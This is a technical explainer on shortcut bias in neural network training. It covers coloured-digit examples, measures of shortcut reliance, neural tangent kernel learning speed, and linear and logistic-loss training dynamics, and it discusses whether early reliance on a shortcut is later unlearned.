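# Shortcut bias during training: is early reliance on shortcuts unlearned, or does it persist?

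## What is shortcut bias, and what would it mean to unlearn it?

Shortcut bias is the tendency of a machine-learning model to rely more than its task warrants on an easy cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. An image classifier meant to recognise cows may respond to grass, because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass, and then fail on a cow at the beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the problem its present name, shortcut learning, and grouped under it work previously labelled dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, among other terms. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector for X-ray scans that did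 well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction.

Networks often pick up the shortcut early. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that networks trained to classify coloured digits learned colour first, and the digit itself became dominant only later. This suggests that longer training might correct shortcut bias, but whether it does depends on the data, the training method and what counts as unlearning.

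### The coloured digits

MNIST is a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. We can divide it into low digits (0 to 4) and high digits (5 to 9), and colour the images so that 90% of the high digits are red and 90% of the low digits are green. The digit's shape is the core feature, which determines the label both in the training data and outside it. Colour is the shortcut feature, which many papers call the "spurious feature". The agreement rate, p, is the share of training images whose colour points to the correct label, here 0.9. Out of 10,000 training images, 9,000 form the majority group, where colour and label agree, and 1,000 form the minority group, where they conflict.

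A classifier that uses only colour gets the 9,000 examples right and the 1,000 wrong, so its average accuracy is a respectable 90% even though it fails completely on one group.

| Classifier | Training images | New images, same mix | New majority images | New minority images | New images, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Colour, with the training exceptions memorised | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
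| Digit only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes how models that over-rely on shortcuts can be accurate on average but no better than guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed. With two classes, a reversed correlation can make accuracy much worse than guessing. If colour matches the label on only 10% of the test images, the colour-only classifier scores 10%.

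In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Martin Arjovsky and colleagues built the two-class version of the task and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The digit therefore predicted the label only 75% of the time, while colour matched the label on 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on test data with the colours reversed. The most accurate classifier on such training data follows colour whenever colour and digit disagree, so there is no reason to expect more of the same training to remove the heavy reliance on colour.

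For this reason, shortcut bias, strictly speaking, means relying on a shortcut more than an optimal classifier for the same data would. With clean labels, the optimal classifier ignores colour, so any reliance on colour is shortcut bias.

### Training, losses and models

The classifier takes in pixels and returns one number, f, which is positive for "high digit" and negative for "low digit". The label y is +1 for a high digit and −1 for a low one. The product y·f is called the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and then grows with the model's confidence. Training starts from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of images, computes how the loss (a numerical penalty for error) would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with another batch.

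In online training every batch is new, so a network can classify minority images correctly only by learning something that holds for minority images in general. With a finite training set the images repeat, and a large enough network can memorise the exceptions. The middle row of the table shows a network that does this. It makes no training errors but has not reduced its reliance on colour at all, so high training accuracy is little evidence that a network has unlearned a shortcut.

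The choice of loss affects how much weight a model puts on a shortcut. Squared loss, (y − f)², is zero at a margin of exactly 1 and penalises larger margins as well as smaller ones. Logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. A model that can use only colour has output a·s, where s is +1 for red and −1 for green. If colour matches the label with probability p = 0.9, squared loss is lowest at a = 2p − 1 = 0.8, and logistic loss is lowest at a = ln(p/(1 − p)), about 2.2. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the logistic value for a network that has learned only the shortcut.

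If the model can also use the digit, as a clean signal of +1 or −1, the best solution under squared loss puts a weight of 1 on the digit and exactly 0 on colour. Under logistic loss there is no best solution, because a larger weight on the digit always lowers the loss. As that weight grows, the best weight on colour approaches ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 at p = 0.9. (This value comes from minimising the loss used by Qiu and colleagues at a fixed p, although they put the limit at zero.) The digit's weight eventually becomes so large that colour no longer changes any answer, so whether the model seems to have unlearned the shortcut depends on whether a researcher inspects its weights or counts its errors.

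How easily a feature can be extracted also depends on the model. A linear model outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect colour simply by adding up the red pixels and subtracting the green ones. It is much less suited to distinguishing low digits from high ones. A network with hidden layers first computes intermediate quantities, called activations, which a final linear layer turns into an answer. These activations are the network's representation. A feature's availability is how easily it can be extracted, as distinct from how well it predicts the label.

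Two theoretical studies illustrate how setups vary. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear model under online SGD with squared loss, in a case where the shortcut alone classifies 90% of examples correctly. Qiu and colleagues also train online and often set p to 0.9, but they use a network with a hidden layer, logistic loss, and a core feature that no weighted sum of the inputs can capture. Because of these differences, the two studies could reach different conclusions about what happens to the shortcut and both be correct.

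### Measuring reliance

The most direct measure is conflict accuracy, the accuracy on test images whose colour points to the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, usually measures the same thing. In a two-class task, random guessing scores about 50% on conflict images, so a score well below 50% is a clear sign that the model follows the shortcut. A middling score is harder to interpret because the model may use colour some of the time or may just recognise digits poorly. Comparing conflict accuracy with accuracy on majority images helps, since poor digit recognition alone should lower both equally.

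Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, wanted a score that also allows for cases where some use of the shortcut is justified. They probe a trained model with n inputs spread evenly over all combinations of the two features, which breaks the correlation that held in training. With ŷ for the model's decision on a probe, and s and c for the values of the shortcut and core features, they define

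reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ·sign(s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(c)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

The first sum is large when decisions agree with the shortcut, and the second is large when they agree with the core feature. If decisions are coded 0 and 1, reliance runs from −1 (core feature only) to +1 (shortcut only), with 0 for equal use. In their synthetic data, the core feature predicts the label only 90% of the time and the two features are correlated, so the optimal classifier uses both. Subtracting its reliance from the model's removes the legitimate part of the model's reliance on the shortcut. For the coloured digits, the optimal classifier scores −1 and the colour-only classifier +1, which gives a shortcut bias of 2. Hermann and colleagues state that both reliance and bias range from −1 to +1, but a difference between two reliance scores can evidently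 be larger.

Li and colleagues compute their score from pairs of images. They count how often the model wrongly separates two images that share a digit class but differ in colour, and how often it wrongly groups two images that share a colour but differ in digit class. A digit-only classifier scores 0 and a colour-only classifier scores 1. The same colour-only model has a bias of 2 on one published scale and 1 on another, so figures from different papers can't be compared directly.

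Decodability measures how well colour can be predicted from the network's internal representation, whereas the previous measures all use its answers. The researcher freezes the network, records its activations on a set of images, and trains a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict colour from those activations. Colour and digit must be unrelated in these images; otherwise the probe could reach 90% accuracy on colour by detecting the digit.

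High decodability does not show that a network uses a feature. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) could decode colour perfectly from the upper layers of two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, before any training, because random weights do not destroy such a simple property. To show that a network has forgotten a feature, researchers therefore need to compare it with the untrained network. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify by one feature, the irrelevant features usually became less decodable than before training, but could still be decoded above chance.

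Probe accuracy also tends to cluster near 100%, so some studies instead report compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values without the network's activations, divided by the number needed when a probe predicts those values from the activations. A compression of 1 means the activations provide no information about the feature, and higher values mean the feature is easier to extract.

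Finally, one can look at the weights. This is straightforward in a linear model, where Jain and colleagues track how far the weight vector points along the shortcut direction and how far along the core direction. Qiu and colleagues do something similar in a network. They sort hidden neurons by the inputs to which each gives most weight, which works because they know which inputs carry which feature. On real images, nobody knows this in advance. The conclusion can also depend on whether one reports absolute or relative weights. If a colour weight stays constant while the digit weight grows tenfold, it has persisted in absolute terms but dwindled relative to the digit weight.

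### Three things "unlearned" can mean

Unlearning a shortcut can mean that a network's answers no longer follow it. This is behavioural unlearning, which conflict accuracy tests. It can also mean that the shortcut has disappeared from the network's activations. This is representational forgetting, and testing for it requires a probe. Finally, it can mean that the change is robust, so that reliance on the shortcut would not return if the data favoured it again. Testing this requires further training.

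A coloured-digit network can pass one test and fail the others. Suppose its last hidden layer has one unit that tracks the digit class and another that tracks colour, with output weights of 5 and 0 respectively. The network classifies every image correctly, including conflict images, but a probe can still read colour perfectly from the colour unit. Now suppose the two output weights are refitted from zero on data with p = 1, where colour and digit predict the label equally well. If the colour unit has the larger activations, gradient descent gives colour more influence on the output, and the network classifies every conflict image by colour.

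Something close to this happens in real language models. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to use word overlap as a shortcut, answering that the second sentence follows when all its words also occur in the first. With ordinary training, the language model BERT was right on 38.9% of the cases where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, though the figure varied widely between runs. The best of several methods designed to discourage the shortcut raised this to 75.3%. With that method, the accuracy of a probe for word overlap also rose, from 88.8% to 93.6%, which means the shortcut had become easier to read from the model's activations.

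Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, examined all three questions in the same models. The models predicted a person's occupation from a short biography, with gender as the shortcut. The bias score was the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in an occupation and the gap between women and men in how often the model recognised that occupation correctly. Ordinary training gave a score of 0.76. Training on a subset with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation gave 0.32, a large behavioural improvement. Gender remained about as easy to extract, with a compression of 3.57 against 4.12. When the researchers then froze the language model and refitted only the classification layer on the original, unbalanced data, the score rose back to 0.70.

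Their figures also suggest that partial forgetting may not be enough. Gender was harder to extract from the balanced-data model than from a language model with random weights, which had a compression of 5.61. By that baseline, the balanced-data model had lost some information about gender, but what remained was enough to bring most of the bias back. The opposite mismatch occurred when names and gendered words were removed from the training biographies, which cut compression to 1.70 but lowered the bias score only to 0.70.

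If a network starts relying on a shortcut again, that is only weak evidence that the shortcut persisted, because almost any network will learn a shortcut if it helps on the training data. It would be stronger evidence if reliance returned faster than it forms in a network that never had the shortcut. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied how quickly abilities return, though they looked at tasks such as counting a given symbol in a string, not at shortcuts. After further training on a different task, the ability seemed to be gone from the model's behaviour, but a linear probe could still recover the old outputs, and a few gradient steps on data that required the ability brought it back.

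## Is a network already inclined towards the shortcut before training?

Li and colleagues write that models often rely on shortcuts at initialisation, when their weights are still random, and cite Hermann and colleagues for this. If so, training would not create the early reliance, and the question would be whether training removes it. But Hermann and colleagues tested only trained models, in both their main experiments and their appendices, after 15 to 100 passes through the training data. Their theoretical argument uses a kernel computed at initialisation, but it is also about the predictions of a network that has fitted the labels.

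An untrained network has not learned to associate colour with label, but there is evidence that its architecture and the training images already make some features easier to learn than others.

### Sensitivity to a feature and preference for a class

An untrained network can respond strongly to colour. One example is a linear model with output 64·u·s + v·c, where s is the colour (+1 or −1), c is the digit class, u and v are random weights of similar size, and 64 is the strength of colour in the input relative to digit class. Colour determines nearly every answer in this model. But u is as likely to be negative as positive, so half of all random starts classify red images as "high" and half as "low". Averaged over many starts, conflict accuracy is 50%.

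Hermann and colleagues' reliance score would not capture this distinction, because it takes absolute values. An untrained model whose answers split cleanly by colour scores +1 even if its labels are reversed. A high score at initialisation would therefore not show that the network tended to match colour to the correct label.

Qiu and colleagues remove the untrained network's accidental sensitivity to features by pairing hidden neurons so that their contributions cancel and the network outputs 0 for every input. The initial gradients still differ between features, so the network can learn one feature faster than another from the first step.

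Untrained networks can also favour a class, which is different from favouring a feature. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, passed photographs of cats and dogs through untrained two-layer convolutional networks. With tanh activations and average pooling, most randomly initialised networks assigned about half the images to each class. With ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) and max pooling, most assigned all the images to a single class.

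The cause is a difference in average outputs. The network has one output per class and predicts the class with the larger output. For fixed weights, each output varies from image to image around a mean that depends on the random weights. If the two means are far apart compared with this variation, the network predicts the same class for almost every image. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) calls this strong initial guessing bias. According to Francazi and colleagues, the choice of activation function, pooling and data standardisation can all produce or strengthen the bias, while depth only amplifies an existing bias.

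A network that labels every coloured digit "high" uses neither colour nor shape. It scores 50% on both conflict and majority images, so its reliance score is 0. If the classes are balanced and the network assigns a share G of the images to the class it predicts most often, its accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − G. Training therefore has to remove this bias towards one class before the network can do well. In Francazi and colleagues' experiments, a stronger initial bias took longer to disappear and delayed the rise in accuracy. A researcher who measures shortcut reliance in the first few steps should therefore check how often the network predicts each class.

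### Features that are easy to read before training

Hermann and Lampinen provide the most direct evidence that networks are inclined towards certain features before training. They compared the features a linear probe could decode from untrained networks with those the same architectures favoured after training. In images of coloured, textured shapes, colour was the easiest to decode before training, followed by shape and then texture.

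They then trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was much more decodable than shape when those were the two features, and shape was much more decodable than texture when those were. This order matched the order of decodability before training in both AlexNet and ResNet-50. The less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label.

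This covers only two pairs of features, and it concerns decodability rather than the networks' answers. A further experiment tested the answers, using strings of 32 bits as inputs. One half of each string held an easy feature, which a weighted sum can detect. The other half held a hard feature based on XOR, a rule that depends on whether two bits differ, so neither bit is informative alone. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They measured reliance on each feature by testing on data where the other did not help predict the label.

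The networks preferred the easy feature even when it was right only 80% of the time. Before training, that feature had also been easier to decode than the other one. Some of this preference may be because the networks had only 256 examples from which to learn the XOR rule, but their behaviour did follow the less predictive feature.

Some of a network's initial structure also persists through training. Hermann and Lampinen compared activations across their image networks and found that a network trained on one feature resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on a different feature.

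In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied the functions that networks with random weights compute, rather than decodability. ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. Tanh networks computed much more complex ones when they were deep or had large weights. Complexity at initialisation correlated strongly with complexity after training, and Teney and colleagues could reduce shortcut learning by choosing an architecture with a different preferred complexity, so the inclination is partly a design choice. But a preference for simple functions at initialisation can't fully explain shortcut bias, because adding layers did not change the simplicity of their random ReLU networks, whereas Hermann and colleagues found that it increases shortcut bias.

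### When availability overrides predictivity

In real images, a feature's availability and predictivity vary along with many other properties, so Hermann and colleagues built synthetic data to control the two separately. Each example has a label and two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time. The sign of the shortcut number matches the label at an agreement rate p of at most 90%.

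The researchers turn each number into an input of 100 values by multiplying it by a random direction, and then add the two inputs together. They vary availability in two ways:

- **Amplification** multiplies a feature's contribution by a constant. It stands for features that are large, intense or repeated, such as a background that fills most of a photograph.
- **Nesting** passes a feature through a random network of one or more layers, so that a model has to undo more steps to recover it.

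The experiments used 3,200 training examples and, by default, an eight-layer ReLU network with squared loss. When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for instance at p = 0.85 with an amplification ratio of 64. They also relied more on a shallowly nested shortcut than on a deeply nested core feature.

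Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Networks with ReLU or tanh activations had a larger bias than otherwise identical linear ones, and a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. Linear models were nearly unbiased because they can compensate for a feature that is 64 times larger with a weight 64 times smaller. The optimal classifier for these data is also linear, so a linear model that minimises squared loss should end up close to it. The nonlinear result is more informative, because those networks could have represented the same classifier but learned a different one.

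The effect also appeared in images. When a circle and a square of varying colour both predicted the label, a ResNet-18 relied more on whichever shape took up more pixels. When the shortcut shape was four times larger, the network relied more on it even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the networks were far more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. Accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or took out the background's colour.

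All of these measurements describe behaviour at the end of training. They show that a bias can remain after many passes through a fixed dataset, but not whether it was larger earlier or whether training on fresh examples would have removed it.

### Learning speed and the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) offers a way to calculate what a network will learn quickly. For two inputs x and x′, it is

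k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output on x would change with each weight. If the kernel value is large, a training step that corrects the output on x′ also moves the output on x. In a very wide network the kernel barely changes during training, so one can compute it at initialisation and use it throughout.

Evaluating the kernel on every pair of training examples gives a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the examples, and each has an eigenvalue, λ. (The corresponding functions, defined for any input, are called eigenfunctions.) For squared loss, and a network whose output starts at zero, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give the standard result:

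error along pattern i at time t = e^(−ηλᵢt) × error along pattern i at the start

where η is the learning rate. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

A linear model of the coloured digits illustrates this. It has only two inputs, the digit class c and an amplified colour 4·s, with p = 0.9. The two eigenvalues, divided by the number of examples, are about 16.7 and 0.35. The pattern with the larger eigenvalue is almost pure colour. When the model has fitted this pattern but made little progress on the other, its output is about 0.78·s + 0.04·c, which is wrong on every conflict image. As the model learns the other pattern, 48 times more slowly, its output approaches c. Without the amplification, fitting the top pattern would give colour and digit equal weights of 0.5.

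The eigenvalues depend only on the inputs and the architecture, so if we swapped all the labels, the model would learn the opposite association between colour and label just as fast. A network can therefore be inclined towards colour before training, in the sense that it learns colour quickly whichever label colour predicts.

Hermann and colleagues also use the NTK, but their argument does not rest on learning speed. They analyse two-layer networks on data where the examples of each class lie very close together. The linear kernel then has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue. Their approximation of the ReLU kernel has two with equal eigenvalues, so the network learns both patterns at the same speed.

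Hermann and colleagues calculate how rescaling one feature would change the fitted prediction. In the linear network, rescaling makes the single pattern larger or smaller as a whole and leaves every decision the same. In the ReLU network, it changes the mix of the two patterns. They measure sensitivity to each feature by differentiating the match between the old and new predictions with respect to that feature's scale. The first eight derivatives are the same for both features, but the ninth is larger for the feature with the larger a·μ, where a is amplification and μ is the distance of the class averages from zero, which increases with predictivity.

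Under this formula, a network choosing between two equally predictive features is biased towards the amplified one. Availability can also override predictivity. A 90% predictive feature has μ of about 1.28 and an 85% predictive feature has μ of about 1.04, so amplifying the weaker predictor by roughly 1.24 is enough to bias the network towards it. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, since a difference that first appears in the ninth derivative is little guide to the bias's size. The theorem also covers only two-layer ReLU networks, which is narrower than the paper's description of shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures.

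### Shortcuts that are common in the data

A network can also favour a shortcut because it is common. Lim and colleagues model the training data as clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. They prove that in a linear network, directions associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster averages are of similar size, so the network learns shortcut directions faster.

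They also find that larger clusters keep more influence after training has converged, which seems to contradict the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased. If the cluster averages are at right angles to one another and have length 1, the final weight on a cluster containing a share π of the data is

π / (σ² + π)

where σ² is the variance within clusters. With σ² = 0.5, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one holding 5% gets 0.09. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. As the variance shrinks, cluster size stops mattering, which is why this effect is absent from Hermann and colleagues' analysis.

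The two papers also measure reliance on the shortcut differently, because Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance of an optimal classifier and Lim and colleagues do not. The weights in this formula belong to the best linear fit, the model that minimises squared loss on the training distribution. More training cannot reduce the shortcut's influence in that model, but its reliance is not excessive when the best linear fit is the baseline.

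To test the idea on real images, Lim and colleagues measured how well different labellings of the data line up with the top eigenvectors of a network's kernel. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels lined up better than the true labels on both Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces. The researchers chose these shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, which weakens this evidence. Their experiment with a small patch added to images of digits avoids much of this problem because they controlled the patch size. The larger the patch, the better the shortcut label lined up with the top eigenvectors.

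### The constant answer that can come first

A network may learn the average of the training labels before it learns either the shortcut or the core feature. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks often begin by giving this average as their answer to every input. If 70% of the digits were high, a network trained with squared loss would first move towards an output of 0.4 for every image. With equal numbers of high and low digits, the average is 0, so this phase is easy to overlook.

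The kernel explains this too. Many networks have bias terms, which are adjustable constants that a layer adds regardless of the input. Even when they start at zero, they increase the kernel value for every pair of inputs by the same amount, which raises the eigenvalue of the constant pattern. Similarity between images also raises this eigenvalue. Convolutional networks without bias terms still moved towards the constant answer on ordinary MNIST digits, but the tendency disappeared when Rubruck and colleagues removed the overlap between classes by placing each digit class in a separate part of a larger image.

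Early in training, a network's predictions can therefore depend little on the input for two reasons. One is initial guessing bias, which comes from the random weights and may favour either class. The other is the constant answer, which the network learns from the labels and which favours the more common class.

### What a frozen kernel leaves out

The NTK account treats the kernel as fixed, so the network never develops new features and only reweights those that its random initial weights provide. Because the representation does not change, the theory cannot describe representational forgetting, or neurons that first respond to colour and later respond to digits.

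With a fixed kernel, the patterns also don't interact. Under squared loss, the error along each one shrinks at its own constant rate, so learning colour early doesn't affect how quickly the network learns the digit. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* describes a network with a trained hidden layer in which the shortcut instead competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it.

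Even within the theory, a high eigenvalue is an imperfect predictor of a feature's influence at the end of training. Lim and colleagues point out that lengthening a cluster's average vector raises its eigenvalue but can lower its weight in the final linear model, so a feature can be learned quickly and still have little influence later. If the training set is finite, the patterns learned slowly may include memorised exceptions as well as the core feature.

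## Does the bias pass by itself in a linear model?

Researchers can solve the training dynamics of linear models exactly, yet the published solutions seem to disagree. Jain and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier learns a shortcut early and later unlearns it. Two other studies of linear classifiers find that the shortcut fades extremely slowly or stays permanently. Each result holds for its own setup, and the setups differ in the loss, the amount of data and the form of the core feature. A linear model has no hidden layer from which a feature could disappear, so these results concern behavioural unlearning, not representational forgetting.

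### Two clusters and one true rule

The inputs in Jain and colleagues' model come from two clusters, much like the red and green images in the coloured-digit task. The cluster centres lie on opposite sides of the origin in d-dimensional space, each at squared distance v from it. Points vary around their centre with variance Δ in every direction. An input is labelled positive if its weighted sum under a fixed weight vector, the true rule, is positive.

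If the true rule points slightly towards the positive cluster, most inputs in that cluster have positive labels and most in the other have negative ones. Cluster membership is then a shortcut that agrees with the label at rate p, and the true rule is the core feature.

The classifier learns a weight vector w by online SGD with squared loss. Instead of following all d weights, Jain and colleagues track three summary quantities, known as order parameters:

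- M is the overlap between w and the direction that separates the clusters. It equals the model's average output on the positive cluster.
- R is the overlap between w and the true rule.
- Q is the squared length of w divided by d. The model's output varies within a cluster with variance ΔQ.

SGD is random, but Jain and colleagues prove that these three quantities follow a predictable path when d is large. Their simulations with 1,000 dimensions closely matched this path. Time t is the number of training examples divided by d.

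With two equally large clusters and one true rule, the average changes in M and R are

dM/dt = η(vα + mβ − (v + Δ)M)

dR/dt = η(β + m(α − M) − ΔR)

where η sets the learning rate, α is 2p − 1, m is the overlap between the true rule and the cluster direction, and β is a constant that depends on Δ and p. For a model that starts with all weights at zero, the solutions are

M(t) = M∞(1 − e^(−η(v+Δ)t))

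R(t) = R∞(1 − e^(−ηΔt)) + (mM∞/v)(e^(−ηΔt) − e^(−η(v+Δ)t))

where M∞ and R∞ are the final values. M approaches its limit with a time constant of 1/(η(v + Δ)), and R approaches its own mostly with a time constant of 1/(ηΔ).

The two time constants differ because the inputs vary more along the line between the cluster centres than in any perpendicular direction. Their variance is v + Δ along that line and Δ in every perpendicular direction, where v comes from the distance between the clusters and Δ from the spread within them. These variances are the eigenvalues that set learning speed in the kernel account. The true rule lies almost entirely in the perpendicular directions, which are learned more slowly.

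Jain and colleagues illustrate this with v = 16, Δ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and p = 0.9. The time constant is 1/(0.5 × 16.1), or about 0.12, for the shortcut and 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 for the true rule. In 1,000 dimensions, these correspond to about 124 and 20,000 examples. The weight vector first turns almost entirely towards the cluster direction. Much later it turns away and lines up almost perfectly with the true rule, which is why they call the shortcut's effect transient.

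### The shortcut weight never falls

In the solution, M rises quickly to M∞ and stays there, so the model never loses any of the shortcut weight it has gained. The weight vector turns away from the cluster direction only because it grows in other directions.

For the same example, the equations give a final M of about 0.80 and a final Q of about 1.32. On the positive cluster, the output has an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 1.32), or about 0.36. An output must be more than 2.2 standard deviations below the average to be negative, which happens for about 1.4% of the cluster, but 10% of the cluster has a negative label. The fully trained model therefore gets only about 14% of conflict examples right, and its overall accuracy has risen from 90% to a little over 91%. For this case, Jain and colleagues plot the loss and the alignment of the weights but not conflict accuracy,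 so the plot doesn't show how little the answers improve.

The alignment figures look much better. By the end, the cosine similarity between the weight vector and the true rule is about 0.97, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. The weight vector's similarity to the cluster direction has dropped from above 0.9 to about 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the true rule. This small excess matters because each cluster's centre is 4 units from the origin, while the spread within a cluster is only about 0.3 in any direction. A slight tilt towards the cluster direction therefore shifts every output in a cluster by a lot.

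More training would not help, because the model is already close to the best linear fit under squared loss. The core feature here is a continuous quantity whose sign gives the label, and a linear model cannot turn it into the outputs of exactly +1 and −1 that squared loss favours. Cluster membership still helps reduce the loss, so the model keeps some weight on this shortcut. In the coloured-digit example with a clean digit signal of +1 or −1, by contrast, the best fit puts no weight on colour.

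Whether this model unlearns the shortcut in its answers depends heavily on the agreement rate. With p = 0.6 and the other settings unchanged, the same calculation gives a final conflict accuracy of about 95%, although the weights go through the same two stages in both cases.

### When the clusters differ in size and spread

Jain and colleagues also use their equations to study fairness. There the clusters stand for groups of people, each with its own true rule, and bias means that the model does better on one group than the other. Bias in this sense differs from shortcut bias, but the shortcut drives the first of its three phases.

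In the simplest case, the two groups share the same centre, so there is no shortcut. If their true rules are similar, the model's loss initially falls faster on the group with the larger variance, roughly in proportion to the standard deviation. In one example, the negative group has ten times the variance of the positive group but makes up only 20% of the data. Its loss falls about three times as fast at first, but the model ends up doing better on the positive group.

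The reversal comes from the length of the weight vector. For a group with variance Δ, the best value of Q is 2/(πΔ), which is about 0.64 for the more variable group and 6.4 for the other. As the weights grow from near zero, Q passes 0.64 early. After that, growth raises the loss on the more variable group while still lowering it on the less variable one. If the learning rate is small, the model ends up favouring the group with the larger product of population share and standard deviation. In this example, the product is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the more variable group and 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.25 for the less variable one.

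Moving the two centres apart adds an earlier phase. In Jain and colleagues' main example, positive labels make up about 67% of the positive group and 56% of the negative group, and the positive group supplies three quarters of the data. In the first phase, the shortcut phase, the model learns to give the positive group positive outputs, which lowers that group's loss. The more variable negative group then reaches a lower loss than the positive group, and in the last phase the positive group again has the lower loss.

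Jain and colleagues also looked for these crossings in nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to detect whether an MNIST digit had been rotated, with digits 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. When both groups had balanced labels but differed in brightness and number of examples, the losses crossed once. When they rotated 30% of one group and 70% of the other, which makes the digit group a shortcut for rotation with p = 0.7, an additional phase appeared.

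On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the same kind of network first did better on the brighter group, then on the darker group if that group was large enough. Varying the group sizes hardly changed the curves until late in training, as the theory predicts. A two-layer network trained on synthetic data with a different optimiser, Adam, also showed the double crossing, in both its error rates and its losses.

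The evidence from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, is weaker. Jain and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only a new final layer, so the trained part was linear. The two groups' accuracies crossed for some pairs of attributes, such as predicting glasses with groups defined by bags under the eyes, but not for several others.

These experiments support the claim that different properties of the data dominate at different times, including in networks with a hidden layer. They provide much weaker evidence about whether a network abandons a shortcut, because they report accuracy for whole groups rather than for conflict examples.

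### What logistic loss does in the long run

If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit. Their direction is known to converge to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The same holds for exponential loss, e^(−margin), which is easier to analyse.

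Whether a shortcut survives under these losses therefore depends on how much weight the maximum-margin classifier puts on it and how long gradient descent takes to reach that classifier.

The simplest dataset in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) has a core feature that equals the label, +1 or −1, and a shortcut that equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut for any p below 1. Any weight on the shortcut would lower the margin of the minority examples, where the shortcut is the opposite of the label, and the core feature would need extra weight to compensate.

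Gradient descent on exponential loss, in very small steps from zero, has an exact solution for these data:

core weight = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

shortcut weight = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

At p = 0.9 the weights develop as follows.

| Training time t | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Shortcut ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 2.02 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 4.12 | 0.26 |
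| 1,000 | 1.10 | 6.40 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 1.10 | 11.00 | 0.10 |

As in Jain and colleagues' model, the shortcut weight never falls. It rises to a limit of ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), the value already given for logistic loss. The core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically, so the ratio would not fall from 10% to 5% until t reached about 6 billion.

This happens because the gradient shrinks as the model improves. At the start, every example has the same loss, so the first steps move the weights in the direction of the average of label times input. For the shortcut, that average is 2p − 1, or 0.8 here. Once the model classifies the examples confidently, the loss and all later updates are tiny.

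Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general theorem for data with many core features. It assumes that the core features determine the label and have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups, so that the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. The shortcut takes the values B and −B. For large t, and up to constant factors, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the output to that of the core features lies between

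ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (K·ln(t + 1)) and ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln(t + 1)

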